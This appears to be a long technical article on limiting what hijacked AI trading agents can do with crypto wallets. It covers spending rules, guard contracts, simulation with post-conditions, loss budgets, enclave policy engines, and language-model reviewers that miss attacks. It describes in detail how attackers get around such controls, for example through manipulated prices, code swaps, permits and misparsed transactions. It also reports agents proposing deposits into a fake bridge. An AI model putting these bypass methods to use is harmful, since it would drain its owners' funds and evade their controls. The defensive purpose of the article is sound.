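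Biconomy, a maker of smart accounts, describes a session key for an agent that moves savings between lending services. The agent may call only the contracts of four services and spend only USDC, up to 10,000. But the deposit function of Aave, one of the four services, lets the caller choose who gets credit for the deposit, so a hijacked agent could deposit the 10,000 USDC in an attacker's name without breaking these rules. Biconomy's policies can also restrict a function's arguments, and the owner should use this to specify who gets credit for deposits.

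An owner should also check whether a limit applies to each transaction or to the total. *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful*, by the security firm Zellic, reports a flaw in one of Biconomy's modules. The module checked that each transfer was below the key's maximum but kept no running total. With a maximum of $10,000, twenty transfers would have emptied the $200,000 vault, although the money could only have gone to a recipient the key was already allowed to pay.

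In ERC-4337 accounts, the module should check the price while the trade runs rather than during validation. Bundlers generally reject requests whose validation depends on outside data that may change before the request runs.

Session keys suit an owner who wants to give an agent temporary access to an account he already uses.

### A purpose-built vault

The remaining option is to write a wallet contract that can do only what the agent needs. If the contract has no delegatecall function, for example, it doesn't need a guard to block delegatecalls. Rivas and colleagues recommend this approach after studying the Bybit theft. Bybit mostly needed to send ether and tokens, but its wallet could run any code that its signers approved.

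The owner of a new vault takes the risk of trusting code that only he and his auditors have checked, whereas thousands of users have tested Safe with their own money. The example vault trades one pair on one exchange, so its contract would be little longer than the pseudocode and an auditor could check it thoroughly. An owner who expects to add exchanges every month would be better off with Roles, where he can change permissions without deploying a new vault.

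DX Terminal Pro is the largest documented use of purpose-built vaults by AI agents. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 21-day event, in which 3,505 agents traded 12 newly created tokens with their users' ether. Trading volume was about $20 million. Each user had one vault and could adjust the agent's strategy, pause the agent or withdraw unspent ether, but could not choose individual trades.

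The software that acted for the agents had an operator role in each vault, which let it submit swaps but not withdraw funds, change the user's settings, transfer ownership or call other contracts. Someone who stole the operator's key could have profited only through trades that were bad for the vault.

The user's settings determined how bad those trades could be. The maximum trade could be set from 5% to 100% of the available ether, and the slippage tolerance from 0.1% to 50%. The loosest settings let the agent spend all the available ether in one trade and accept half the expected return. Limits also have to suit the market. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so the example vault's 99% price check would have rejected every trade.

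Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled, counting only requests that had already passed the policy checks. If an agent made 1,000 requests and the policy layer rejected 400, the success rate would be 100% as long as the other 600 settled. The figure measures how reliably approved trades reached the blockchain, but not how often the agents made forbidden requests or whether their trades were any good.

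Members of DX Research Group, which ran the event, wrote the study and did not test the vaults against attackers. The study is good evidence that thousands of agents can trade for three weeks with a role that cannot withdraw funds, but much weaker evidence that the role would withstand a determined thief.

It also describes trades that such a role doesn't prevent. In tests before the launch, agents misunderstood one token's rules and placed 4,938 orders to sell it in three hours, although its holders were due compensation. During the event, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. A limit on each vault can't prevent many agents from making the same permitted trade at once and moving the price against each other.

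### EIP-7702 and ERC-8196

EIP-7702, in force on Ethereum since the Pectra upgrade of May 2025, allows a plain account to adopt the code of a contract, so the owner can add session keys and spending limits without moving funds to a new address. But whoever holds the account's original private key can still send transactions that ignore the new code, or replace the code. An owner who uses EIP-7702 should give the agent a session key and store the original key elsewhere. For a new vault, a smart account with no such key is safer.

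ERC-8196 is a draft Ethereum standard specifically for AI agents' wallets. Each policy lists permitted actions, permitted and forbidden contracts, start and end dates, and a maximum value per transaction and, optionally, per day. The draft has no field for the recipient, the token pair or the price, so a wallet that checks only the listed fields could let an agent sell $10,000 of USDC for almost nothing and send the proceeds to a stranger.

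The maximums are also in wei, the smallest unit of ether. A swap that sells USDC sends no ether, so a wallet that counted only ether would count a $10,000 sale as zero spending.

The draft also requires wallets to reject any agent whose risk score is above `minVerificationScore`, because a low score means low risk. A developer who relied on the field's name would treat it as a minimum and admit the riskiest agents. The vault's owner could use ERC-8196 as a format for part of his policy, but he would still have to write the most important rules himself.

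### How attackers get around the rules

Even a complete set of rules can fail if the contract applies them only to the outer call of a batch, because it then checks a request to a batching contract and misses an approval inside. According to Gnosis Guild's *Transaction Unwrapping*, the owner of a Roles contract can install an adapter that unpacks a batch so that Roles checks each call separately. Some exchanges have their own batch functions, which also need to be unpacked. The simplest solution for the vault is to forbid batches, because its swap function already handles the approval and the trade together.

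The guard also cannot block spending under token approvals that the owner granted before adding it. For example, an exchange with an unlimited USDC approval can still collect the wallet's USDC. The owner should therefore cancel all existing approvals before relying on the guard, or start with a new address. The pseudocode avoids leaving new approvals open by approving the exact amount and setting the approval back to zero after the trade. Permits need a separate control because they are signatures that never become wallet transactions.

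An allowlist identifies a contract by its address, but the code behind an address can change. Many contracts are proxies, which forward each call to a second contract that holds the program. Bybit's wallet was a proxy. Whoever controls a proxy's upgrades can replace the program while the address stays on the vault's allowlist. Checking a hash of the proxy's code does not detect the replacement, because an upgrade leaves that code unchanged.

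The owner can choose an exchange whose contracts nobody can upgrade, or have the policy engine stop trading when it detects an upgrade. If he does neither, the exact approval still limits what a malicious new version of the exchange could collect to the $10,000 approved for the current trade, and the balance check reverts the trade unless the vault receives at least 99% of the fair amount.

That protection depends on the reference price, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. The most dangerous source for this price is the exchange pool the vault trades in. An attacker can buy enough WETH there to push its price to $5,000, so the vault receives two WETH for its $10,000 instead of four. The price check accepts the trade because it uses the same distorted price. The attacker then sells the WETH back at the higher price.

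The reference price should therefore come from somewhere else. *Oracles & Risks* describes how the trading protocol Smilee trades on the exchange Uniswap but compares each price with one from Chainlink, a service that publishes market prices on blockchains. A swap of ether reverts if the two prices differ by more than 1.5%. The limits for two smaller tokens are 2% and 2.5%.

An outside price source can still lag the market. If it publishes a new price only after the market has moved by 0.5%, an honest trade may use up half of the vault's 1% tolerance before fees. The owner might then want to raise the tolerance to Smilee's 1.5%, which would increase the largest daily loss from $400 to $600.

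## Checking what a transaction will do before and while it executes

The vault's contract can rely on a few fixed rules because the vault makes only one kind of trade. An agent that also pays invoices, deposits savings or tries new exchanges needs a more general check, because the same permitted call can have very different effects. The call data for a swap looks the same whether the pool pays out a fair amount or 1% of it. An allowlist blocks every pool the owner hasn't approved, including honest ones, and doesn't check what an approved pool pays out.

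### Simulation and state drift

Simulating the transaction gives a policy engine more information. The engine runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state, checks how each of the wallet's balances changed, which approvals remain and who received money, and then discards the copy. Wallet apps also simulate transactions for people. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* describes a preview of the tokens that will enter and leave the user's account.

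A simulation can mislead even if nothing on the blockchain changes. In a "red pill" attack, a malicious contract detects that it is running in a simulation and behaves harmlessly until the real transaction. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 browser wallets and transaction checkers and found ways to abuse all of them. It also notes that a transaction's result may depend on the time or the network fee, either of which can differ from the simulation. The simulation's data may also be false, because even wallets that simulate locally usually fetch the blockchain's state from an outside provider and trust it, as *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* explains.

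A simulation that is accurate when it runs can be wrong by the time the transaction executes, because the contract's state can change in between. This is called state drift. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports a theft of 143.45 ether, about $460,895, that exploited it. A phishing site offered the victim free ether to claim, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny incoming payment. The attackers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

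Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh the simulation before critical operations. That could have prevented this theft, because the change came before the signature. It doesn't protect against changes between signing and execution, which is when nearly all the delay occurs for an agent that signs a fraction of a second after simulating.

Some wallets therefore check the result on the blockchain as well. MetaMask's smart accounts have "enforced simulations", which revert a transaction if its result doesn't match the preview. They work on 15 networks and are on by default for contracts that MetaMask does not trust. Phantom, a wallet for the Solana blockchain, adds similar checks to transactions and warns developers that the checks can make an otherwise successful transaction fail.

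Enforcing the preview protects a person who reads it and rejects a bad trade. A hijacked agent would accept the bad trade, and the wallet would then enforce the previewed result. So an agent's transactions need to be checked against the owner's rules as well as the simulation.

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

*Proof-Gated Signing*, published in September 2026 by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, combines a simulation, a written policy and post-conditions. A program called the guard holds the signing key. The agent sends it a batch of one or more calls, and the guard goes through five steps:

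1. Simulate: the guard runs the batch on a copy of the blockchain.
2. Extract the effects: it records the gain or loss in every asset it has a price for, along with remaining approvals, payments and changes of contract ownership. It refuses the batch if money goes to a plain account that is not an approved payee, an untrusted spender keeps an approval, a contract owned by the wallet changes hands, or a token without a price moves.
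3. Prove the policy: a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for prices within a stated band at which the simulated result would lose too much. If it finds any, the guard refuses and gives the agent those prices as the reason.
4. Compile post-conditions: the guard turns the simulated result into limits. The wallet may spend no more than it did in the simulation, must receive at least 99% of the simulated amount, and may not lose any other priced asset. The solver then checks every outcome within these limits at every price in the band. If some outcome would break the policy, the guard removes the 1% tolerance and tries again, and refuses if that fails too.
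5. Execute atomically: the guard signs a call containing the batch and its post-conditions. The wallet records its balances, runs the batch and reverts everything unless all the post-conditions hold.

Since the trade and the check are parts of one transaction, nobody can change the blockchain's state between them.

The policy limits what Ghosh calls unexplained loss. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance of asset *a*, pₐ its price, and πₐ the amount of it that went to approved payees. The loss L and the value V that left the wallet, apart from approved payments, are

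L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) pₐ

and the policy requires

L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ W_max.

In the paper's tests, *s* is 3% and *f* is a fixed allowance of $25. W is the loss so far in the session, and W_max is the session's loss budget of $5,000.

The soundness theorem connects this policy to the transaction that actually runs. Let *c* be the lowest balance changes that the post-conditions permit. Suppose the solver has shown that

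L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f and W + L(Δ, p) ≤ W_max

for every price *p* in the band and every outcome Δ ≥ *c*. If the transaction then completes without reverting, its result satisfies the policy at every price in the band, whatever happened on the blockchain after the simulation. The proof is short. A completed transaction must have Δ ≥ *c*, because the wallet would otherwise have reverted it, and the solver has already covered every such outcome.

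The theorem holds even if the simulation was inaccurate. If a dishonest data provider fakes the simulated balances, the trade either reverts or ends within the per-trade limit, provided the guard's prices are right. Approvals are less secure because the guard caps only those it has observed, and a faked simulation could hide one.

Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver, since the worst case always lies at the edge of the price band and a short calculation would find it. A solver becomes useful for more complicated policies, such as one in which the prices of several assets move together.

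### A $10,000 trade

Suppose the vault's agent proposes to sell 10,000 USDC when WETH costs $2,500, and the simulation returns 3.98 WETH. The paper's price band is 0.5% either way. The worst case for this trade is that USDC is worth $1.005 and WETH only $2,487.50, which gives a loss of

10,000 × $1.005 − 3.98 × $2,487.50 = $149.75.

The limit is 3% × $10,050 + $25 = $326.50, so the simulated trade passes. The guard then applies the 1% tolerance, which sets a floor of 0.99 × 3.98 = 3.9402 WETH. At the floor and the same prices, the loss is

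$10,050 − 3.9402 × $2,487.50 = $248.75.

This is still below the limit, so the guard signs. If another trader then buys ahead of the vault and cuts its return to 3.6 WETH, the wallet ends up below the floor and reverts the trade. The vault keeps its 10,000 USDC. Without the floor, it would have lost $1,000.

The vault's own contract is stricter here, because it requires 3.96 WETH, which limits the loss to $100 at the market price. With the paper's settings, the guard would sign a trade with a simulated return as low as about 3.91 WETH, a loss of about $228. The $25 allowance would also let a $20 swap pass even if it returned nothing, and only the session budget limits how often that can happen. Proof-Gated Signing is more useful for a wallet that makes many kinds of transaction, where the owner could not write a separate rule for each.

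The guard also fixes its floor when it signs. If ether falls to $2,400 before the trade executes, 10,000 USDC should buy about 4.17 WETH, but the floor is still 3.9402 and a front-runner can take much of the difference. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the new price is outside the band. *ERC-8377* (Firdani, 2026), a draft standard, instead calculates the floor from a reference price when the trade executes, as the vault's contract does. It also adds an optional deadline, because the owner may no longer want the trade even at a fair price.

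### The 260-scenario test

Ghosh tested the system on a local blockchain with a wallet holding about $1.85 million. He scripted 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of honest activity, with ten variants of each. He counted a scenario as harmful if, without any defence, more than $1 reached an attacker or an address from which nobody can recover it, or the attacker took over the wallet's treasury contract.

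| Defence | Harmful cases prevented (of 140) | Honest cases passed (of 120) | Value lost to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, no post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

State drift accounts for most of the differences. In 50 of the harmful cases, the attacker changed the blockchain's state between the check and the execution, for example by trading ahead of the wallet, replacing a pool's code or raising a token's transfer fee. Simulation without post-conditions missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 and stopped the other ten, all code replacements, only because the pool was not on its list.

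With post-conditions, 40 of the 50 transactions reverted. In the other ten, the attacker read the post-conditions in the public pool of pending transactions and looked for a profitable trade that they would allow. He found none, because he would have had to pay the exchange's 0.3% fee twice. With other pools or trade sizes, he might have taken up to about 1% of what the wallet was due.

Ten of the reverted transactions were payments in a token whose owner had set its transfer fee to zero during the simulation and then raised it to between 30% and 90%. The wallet's balance fell by exactly the simulated amount, so a check on that balance alone would have passed. A post-condition setting a minimum on what the payee received caught the problem. An audit of the first draft had found that the guard counted the amount sent as the amount paid. Ghosh corrected this error and then added these cases.

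The three honest swaps that the guard refused were each for at least $100,000 in a small pool. They would have cost 2.2% to 2.6%, within the 3% limit, but the guard calculated their cost at the worst prices in the band.

The post-conditions added a median of about 41,000 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), or 46% for these small transactions. With ether at $2,500, this costs about $1 at a gas price of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) and $0.10 at 1 gwei. The guard typically took 0.16 seconds to decide.

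Ghosh designed both the defence and the test, and he warns against treating 93.6% as an estimate for real-world attacks. The comparison with simulation depends heavily on his choice of attacks. Simulation prevented 81 of the 90 harmful cases that did not involve drift, so it would have scored much better on a test with fewer drift cases. He did not measure how often real transactions drift.

On-chain checks in general have better historical evidence. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added one check to each contract exploited in 28 real thefts on Ethereum. When they replayed the thefts, all 28 failed. They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, and 98.3% ran as before. The largest group of checks, eight of the 28, concerned prices and slippage.

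But they knew the attack when they wrote each check, and had up to eight hours to study it. Three automatic tools, which did not have this advantage, found only two of the 28. The experiment shows that a suitable check can stop a real theft and leave nearly all other transactions alone. It is much weaker evidence that a wallet's owner will choose the right check beforehand.

Companies that manage money on blockchains already use post-conditions. Gauntlet attaches code to its vaults that compares a swap's minimum return with a reference price before the swap. Afterward, the code checks balances and looks for remaining approvals. A failure at any point reverts the whole batch. Such code can have flaws. An audit published by Cantina describes a vault that could count tokens from a second swap as proceeds of the first, and so accept a ruinous price.

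### Language models as reviewers

An operator could also ask a second language model to review each transaction. Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the agent's task and the decoded calls for 120 of his scenarios, half of them harmful. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same cases.

He then also gave the reviewer the simulation results. The overall rate stayed at 58.3%, but the reviewer made different errors. It now caught all five cases of a fake exchange pool, up from one, and approved 98% of honest transactions, up from 85%. But it also approved all five attacks in which the attacker replaced a pool's code before execution, up from two. The simulation had run before the replacement and showed no problem, which apparently led the reviewer to approve the attacks. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but an operator should not assume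 that more information makes a reviewer safer.

From the calls alone, the reviewer rejected all five large swaps whose minimum return was zero, before anyone had exploited them. The simulation could not show this danger. The reviewer also rejected all five harmless swaps with the same setting.

The reviewer did worst with a fake bridge, a contract that appears to move money to another blockchain but sends it to the attacker. It approved every deposit, with and without the simulation. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku ignored a forged invoice and an advertisement for a fake pool, but both proposed the fake-bridge deposit. Proof-Gated Signing blocked it because money left the wallet and nothing came back. A deposit in a genuine bridge has the same effect on the wallet, so owners who want to use bridges have to list the ones they trust.

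Weaker models do much worse, even when they judge a transaction after it has executed. Rahman and Sakib (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, built a bridge on a local copy of Solana, attacked it in four ways and gave the transaction records to five open-weight models, one of them in two modes. In five of the six configurations, the model almost always recognized an attack in which someone took over the administrator role without the current administrator's signature, but it also flagged legitimate changes of administrator nearly as often. For the other three attacks, the models identified the cause in only 6% of runs on average.

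One of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged all 400 records of blocked attacks but only 100 of the 400 records of successful ones. It seems to have responded to the failed transaction rather than to the theft. A reviewer like this would alert the vault's owner whenever the guard contract blocked an attack, but usually not when an attacker had taken money.

A good reviewer can still help by holding back a trade that satisfies every rule but looks odd, but it should not be able to approve a trade that breaks any of them.

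### Slow drains and loss budgets

In all nine attacks that Proof-Gated Signing failed to prevent, the attacker ran a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price, and the hijacked agent traded there 20 to 30 times. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which the policy allows because some legitimate swaps cost that much. A stricter limit per trade would block those legitimate swaps, and the attacker could respond by taking a little less each time.

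Even a perfect check of each trade can miss a violation of a cumulative limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. No single purchase contains the information needed to detect this, so something has to keep a running total.

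For trading losses, that total is a loss budget, and the guard refuses any trade that could push losses past it. In Ghosh's test with a $5,000 budget, the attacker took between $4,530 and $4,760, over 90% of the budget, compared with between $5,700 and $10,800 without any defence. Owners should therefore set a budget they can afford to lose in full, and make sure a hijacked agent cannot renew it by starting a new session.

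The guard also has to count trades it has signed that have not yet settled. Suppose the session has lost $4,800 and the agent requests two trades, each of which could lose $150. Either could bring the total to $4,950, but together they could bring it to $5,100. The guard can avoid this by deducting each trade's largest possible loss when it signs and returning the unused part after settlement.

A budget can also block honest trades, because fees and ordinary price movements use it up. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each. The budget ran out in three sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions, and the guard refused nine transactions as a result. It refused four more as too costly for their size, and another four would have failed anyway. When he let the pools' prices drift away from the guard's fixed reference price, the number of transactions that passed fell from 183 to 155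 of 200.

He suggests letting the budget grow with trading volume. That would suit a busy honest agent, but an attacker could enlarge the budget by making the agent trade back and forth. Alternatively, the budget could count only unusual losses. Firdani's draft separates a swap's expected cost, such as a 0.3% fee, from any further shortfall, so a budget could count only the shortfall. The owner must then set the expected cost, since a hijacked agent would set it high. Fees would also need a separate limit, because an attacker who supplies the pool's funds can collect the fees on the vault's trades.

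The vault's daily total and price check already limit its losses to $400 a day. A direct loss budget of $400 a day would let an honest agent trade more. If each $10,000 trade costs $30 in fees, the agent could make 13 trades a day instead of four, and a hijacked agent could still lose only $400.

But a loss budget, like the price check, fails if an attacker can distort the reference price, so the owner still needs the daily total. He could add the loss budget and raise the daily total from $40,000 to $80,000, which would double the number of honest trades. It would also double what he could lose in a day if the price check failed completely.

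Enzyme, a platform for investment funds on blockchains, offers a loss budget that refills continuously over seven days. The budget's stated purpose is to slow a malicious manager enough for investors to notice and leave. With a maximum of 10%, the manager can lose 10% at once and then nearly another 10% over the next week as the budget refills. An owner who will accept a loss of $1,000 in any week should therefore set the maximum at $500.

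### What the guard must control

The guard's calculations miss some losses. The guard doesn't track collectibles or other assets without a balance it can read and price, and it doesn't check permits, which need a separate rule.

The guard must also be the only holder of the signing key. In Ghosh's design, the wallet enforces whatever post-conditions arrive with the signed call, and it has a second function that runs transactions without post-conditions. An agent or a thief with the key could use that function, or attach ones that permit everything. The vault's fixed limits don't have this weakness, because they apply to anyone who uses the agent's key. An owner who adopts Proof-Gated Signing should keep those limits in place and store the key where only the guard can use it, such as in an enclave.

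## Running the policy engine and the signing key in an enclave

Turnkey, the wallet company that runs its software in AWS Nitro Enclaves, offers this arrangement as a service. The owner keeps the agent's session key in Turnkey's enclaves and writes rules for its use, and the agent can request signatures but never holds the key. Turnkey (2025) describes dividing the work among several enclaves and treating everything outside them as untrusted, including its own database and the coordinator program that carries messages between the enclaves.

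### One request, from the agent to the signature

Suppose the agent wants the vault to sell 10,000 USDC for WETH. The request goes through five steps:

1. Request: the agent builds an unsigned transaction that calls the vault's swap function. It adds the current time and signs the whole request with an API key. This key identifies the agent to Turnkey but has no power on the blockchain.
2. Parse: the Parser enclave reads the transaction, extracts details such as the contract and the chain, and signs the result.
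3. Authorize: the Policy Engine enclave finds the agent's public key in the owner's account data, checks the request's signature and refuses any request more than an hour old. It then evaluates the owner's rules and issues a signed ruling that contains both the request and the decision.
4. Sign: the Signer enclave checks the ruling, decrypts the session key, signs the transaction and discards the decrypted key.
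5. Submit: the agent receives the signed transaction and sends it to the network.

Another enclave, the Notarizer, signs the owner's account data, including the users, rules and encrypted keys. The Policy Engine and the Signer reject data without this signature, so a database administrator cannot add himself as a user.

The enclaves cannot call one another, so the coordinator passes each result to the next enclave. Each enclave signs its results, and the others know its public key. A hostile coordinator can therefore delay or drop a request but cannot forge a ruling. It also cannot substitute another transaction after approval, because the Signer takes the transaction from the ruling.

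In a joint article, AWS and Turnkey claim that even a fully compromised agent cannot move funds outside the policy. This is true only if the rules permit no more than the owner intended and the Parser interprets each transaction as the blockchain will. Neither an enclave nor Turnkey's boot and app proofs can guarantee these conditions. The proofs are evidence of what code Turnkey's enclaves run and the decisions they produced.

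Turnkey also claims that changing the policies would change the enclave's measurement. That does not fit its whitepaper, in which the rules reach the Policy Engine as data with each request and so are not part of the measurement.

### The vault's rules in Turnkey's policy language

The owner first uploads the vault contract's interface, which lists the contract's functions and their arguments. Rules can then refer to an argument by name, as Turnkey's *Using ABIs and IDLs to control transaction signing* explains. Without the interface, a rule has to refer to an argument by its byte position in the call data.

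This rule lets the agent sell up to 10,000 USDC for WETH through the vault. The condition is split over several lines here for readability:

```
"effect":    "EFFECT_ALLOW"
"consensus": "approvers.any(user, user.id == '<AGENT>')"
"condition": "eth.tx.chain_id == 1
              && eth.tx.to == '<VAULT>'
              && eth.tx.value == 0
              && eth.tx.function_name == 'swap'
              && eth.tx.contract_call_args['target'] == '<EXCHANGE>'
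              && eth.tx.contract_call_args['sell'] == '<USDC>'
              && eth.tx.contract_call_args['buy'] == '<WETH>'
              && eth.tx.contract_call_args['recipient'] == '<VAULT>'
              && eth.tx.contract_call_args['amount'] <= 10000000000"
```

USDC has six decimal places, so the last number means 10,000 USDC. A second rule, for trades in the other direction, reverses the order of the two tokens and sets the maximum to 4000000000000000000, or four WETH.

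Four WETH are worth $10,000 only while WETH costs $2,500. If the price doubles, the rule permits a $20,000 sale, and only the contract's limit stops it. The rule also cannot require a return of at least 99% of the fair amount, because it has no current price. For the daily total, Turnkey's blog mentions spending caps over a period, but the whitepaper describes a Policy Engine that keeps no records between requests. The account data it receives also include no running total. The owner should keep all three limits in the contract.

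The policy engine is still useful because it stops the key from signing anything other than a swap and can require a second approval. The owner could let the agent trade up to $2,000 alone and require his own approval as well as the agent's for anything larger. Other services support rules too complicated for such expressions. Cubist's *Introducing programmable key management policies* describes running ordinary programs as signing policies inside an enclave.

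### How rules combine

An account usually has several rules, and two of them may disagree about a request. Turnkey's *Policy overview* resolves this in a fixed order:

1. If enough of the account's root users approve the request, Turnkey allows it without consulting the rules.
2. Otherwise, if any applicable rule denies the request, Turnkey refuses it.
3. Otherwise, if any applicable rule allows it, Turnkey allows it.
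4. Otherwise, Turnkey refuses it.

The agent needs its own user, outside the root group. A new account has one root user, who can approve any action alone. If a developer gives the agent that user's API key, the agent can sign anything, however strict the rules are.

Default refusal also has exceptions. Users can change their own credentials unless a rule forbids it, so a thief with the agent's API key could register a second key and keep using it after the owner deleted the stolen one. The owner should add a rule that denies the agent's user the right to create API keys or other credentials.

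A deny rule can fail to block a request because, according to Turnkey, a rule that causes an error has no effect. The engine evaluates every part of a condition, and referring to a field that the request lacks causes an error. For example, an owner might write one rule that denies any signature made with either a certain wallet or a certain separate private key. Each signing request uses only one or the other, so half of the condition always causes an error and the rule never denies anything. Splitting it into two rules, one for the wallet and one for the private key, would work.

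The language also gives "and" and "or" equal precedence and groups them from left to right, whereas many programming languages group "and" first. An owner may want to deny all transactions to contract A, but only those to contract B that send ether. If he writes "A or B and sends ether" without parentheses, the engine denies only transactions to either contract that send ether. If A were a token contract, the rule would not stop a token approval, because approvals send no ether.

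Narrow permissions are therefore safer than a broad permission with denials for the exceptions. An error in a permission makes Turnkey refuse a legitimate request, which the owner will soon notice.

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, a proposed protocol for agents' payments published in March 2026, does without denials. Each policy applies eight checks in order:

1. The amount is within the limit for one transaction.
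2. The time is within permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the address allowlist.
4. The blockchain is on the chain allowlist.
5. The function is on the method allowlist.
6. If the policy requires a review of the first payment, the agent has already made one under it.
7. Enough money will remain afterward.
8. The payment fits the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

The budget check comes last because passing it also reserves the money. A request is approved if it passes all eight checks of any one policy, so the most permissive matching policy determines the outcome. If no policy approves the request, a person reviews it.

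This can give an agent a permission that its owner never intended. Suppose the owner lets the agent pay a market-data provider up to $50 at a time. To pay an auditor $4,000, the owner then adds a temporary policy with a $5,000 limit but forgets to fill in the address allowlist. In AESP an empty allowlist permits every address, so until the temporary policy expires, the agent can pay anyone up to $5,000 at a time within that policy's budgets. The $50 limit no longer caps even payments to the data provider. Requiring a review of the first payment would help only once, because after the owner approved the auditor's payment, the agent could pay a stranger under the same policy without another review.

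Permissions add up the same way on Turnkey, but there the owner could add a rule denying payments to any address outside a master list. In AESP, the owner has to make every policy narrow.

AESP keeps its key and policy engine in a separate software process rather than a hardware enclave, so it does not protect the key from the machine's administrator. Wang predicts that the checks will block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions and describes a test with 1,500 requests, but reports no results from it.

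### Which checks Privy and Coinbase run inside the enclave

A service can keep the signing key in an enclave but run its policy checks on an ordinary server. An intruder on that server could then approve their own request, and the enclave would sign it. An owner choosing a service therefore needs to know where each check runs.

Privy, another wallet company, says that its enclave verifies the signature on each request and evaluates all policy rules before signing. Privy splits each private key into two shares, one held by the enclave and one by Privy's servers outside it. The enclave combines them only for as long as it takes to carry out a request. Compliance screening and transaction simulation, which Privy says are not policy enforcement, may run outside the enclave. The enclave may therefore not protect the simulation that an owner relies on to detect a bad trade.

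Turnkey, a competitor, disputes part of this, claiming in *Security* that only some of Privy's policies run inside the enclave. Customers can't yet check this themselves, because Privy lists access to its enclaves' attestations as "coming soon".

Coinbase generates keys and signs transactions in AWS Nitro Enclaves, according to its document *Security*. It authenticates each request with a secret held by the developer. Its rules accept or reject an operation based on criteria such as the recipient's address or the amount of ether. They can cover one account or a whole project, and the engine evaluates them from top to bottom, according to *CDP Wallet Policies*. Protecting the key does not by itself protect these rules, so the vault's owner should have Coinbase confirm that the enclave evaluates them too.

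### What an enclave can control that a contract cannot

Other traders can read in the vault's contract that it accepts 99% of the reference price and plan trades that return exactly that. A policy engine can hide its rules from them, but not always from the service that runs it. Turnkey can answer a request to list an account's policies from outside its enclaves, so an owner who uses it should assume that the company can read his rules.

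An enclave can also restrict keys on blockchains that have no general smart contracts. Bitcoin can require several signatures or a waiting period, but it cannot run the vault's contract. Turnkey's rules, for example, can check a Bitcoin transaction before it is signed and permit payments only to the owner's address. But the rules can use only the transaction's standard fields, which do not include the amounts of its inputs. The fee is the difference between inputs and outputs, so the rules cannot limit it. A hijacked agent could send a small sum to the owner and leave the rest as a fee. The policy engine is also the only control, since there is no guard contract, so anyone who obtains the key can take all the bitcoin.

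The most important addition for a trading agent is control over signatures that never become transactions from its account, such as token permits. Many exchanges also accept orders as signed messages and settle them later. On Ethereum, most of these messages use the EIP-712 format, which labels each field so that a policy engine can read the token, the spender and the amount.

The example vault is safe from such messages because its money belongs to a contract that accepts only calls to its swap and withdraw functions. Suppose, however, that the owner also keeps 50,000 USDC in a plain account, with its key in Turnkey's enclaves, so that the agent can trade on an exchange that settles signed orders. A permit for this account needs a rule like the following:

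```
eth.eip_712.domain.name == 'USD Coin'
&& eth.eip_712.primary_type == 'Permit'
&& eth.eip_712.message['spender'] == '<exchange, in lowercase>'
&& eth.eip_712.message['value'] <= 10000000000
&& activity.type == 'ACTIVITY_TYPE_SIGN_RAW_PAYLOAD_V2'
```

The sample rules in Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* are looser and unsafe to copy unchanged. The one for USDC permits doesn't check the spender or the amount, so a hijacked agent could sign a permit giving an attacker all 50,000 USDC. Another, labelled as allowing permissions below 100 USDC, approves a batch if *any* entry is below that amount. An attacker could put one USDC in the first entry and 49,999 in the second. Replacing `.any()` with `.all()` fixes this, although the rule would still need to check the spender.

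A third sample rule covers Hyperliquid, a derivatives exchange where an account can authorize another key to trade for it. The rule checks that the message is such an authorization but doesn't check which key is being authorized. A hijacked agent could authorize the attacker's key, and orders signed with that key would bypass the policy engine.

Some programs ask a wallet to sign a bare hash, without the message behind it. This is even more dangerous, because a policy engine cannot tell whether the hash represents a login, a permit or a transaction that empties the account. It could also represent an EIP-7702 authorization, which can let a stranger spend the account's money. Turnkey warns that no policy can stop a key from signing such an authorization if the key may sign bare hashes, and recommends permitting only EIP-712 messages for keys that must not sign authorizations. AESP offers no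 way to sign a bare hash.

### When the parser misreads a transaction

A policy engine applies its rules to its decoded version of a transaction, but the network executes the transaction's bytes. If the engine decodes those bytes differently from the network, it can approve one action and sign a transaction that performs a different one.

The interface that the owner uploads can introduce errors. A function's identifier depends on its name and the types of its arguments, not on the arguments' names. Suppose a function takes a sender's address and a recipient's address, and the uploaded interface swaps the two names. Every transaction will still decode without an error, but the rule for the recipient will check the sender, and an attacker can put any recipient in the other field.

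A parser's output may also be accurate but incomplete. On Solana, Turnkey lists the token transfers a transaction makes directly but not those made by programs it calls, so a rule that caps the listed transfers does not count the money those programs move. Solana transactions can also take addresses from a table stored on the blockchain. Turnkey does not look up these addresses and shows a placeholder instead, so a rule that denies payments to a known thief will miss a payment if the thief's address comes from a table.

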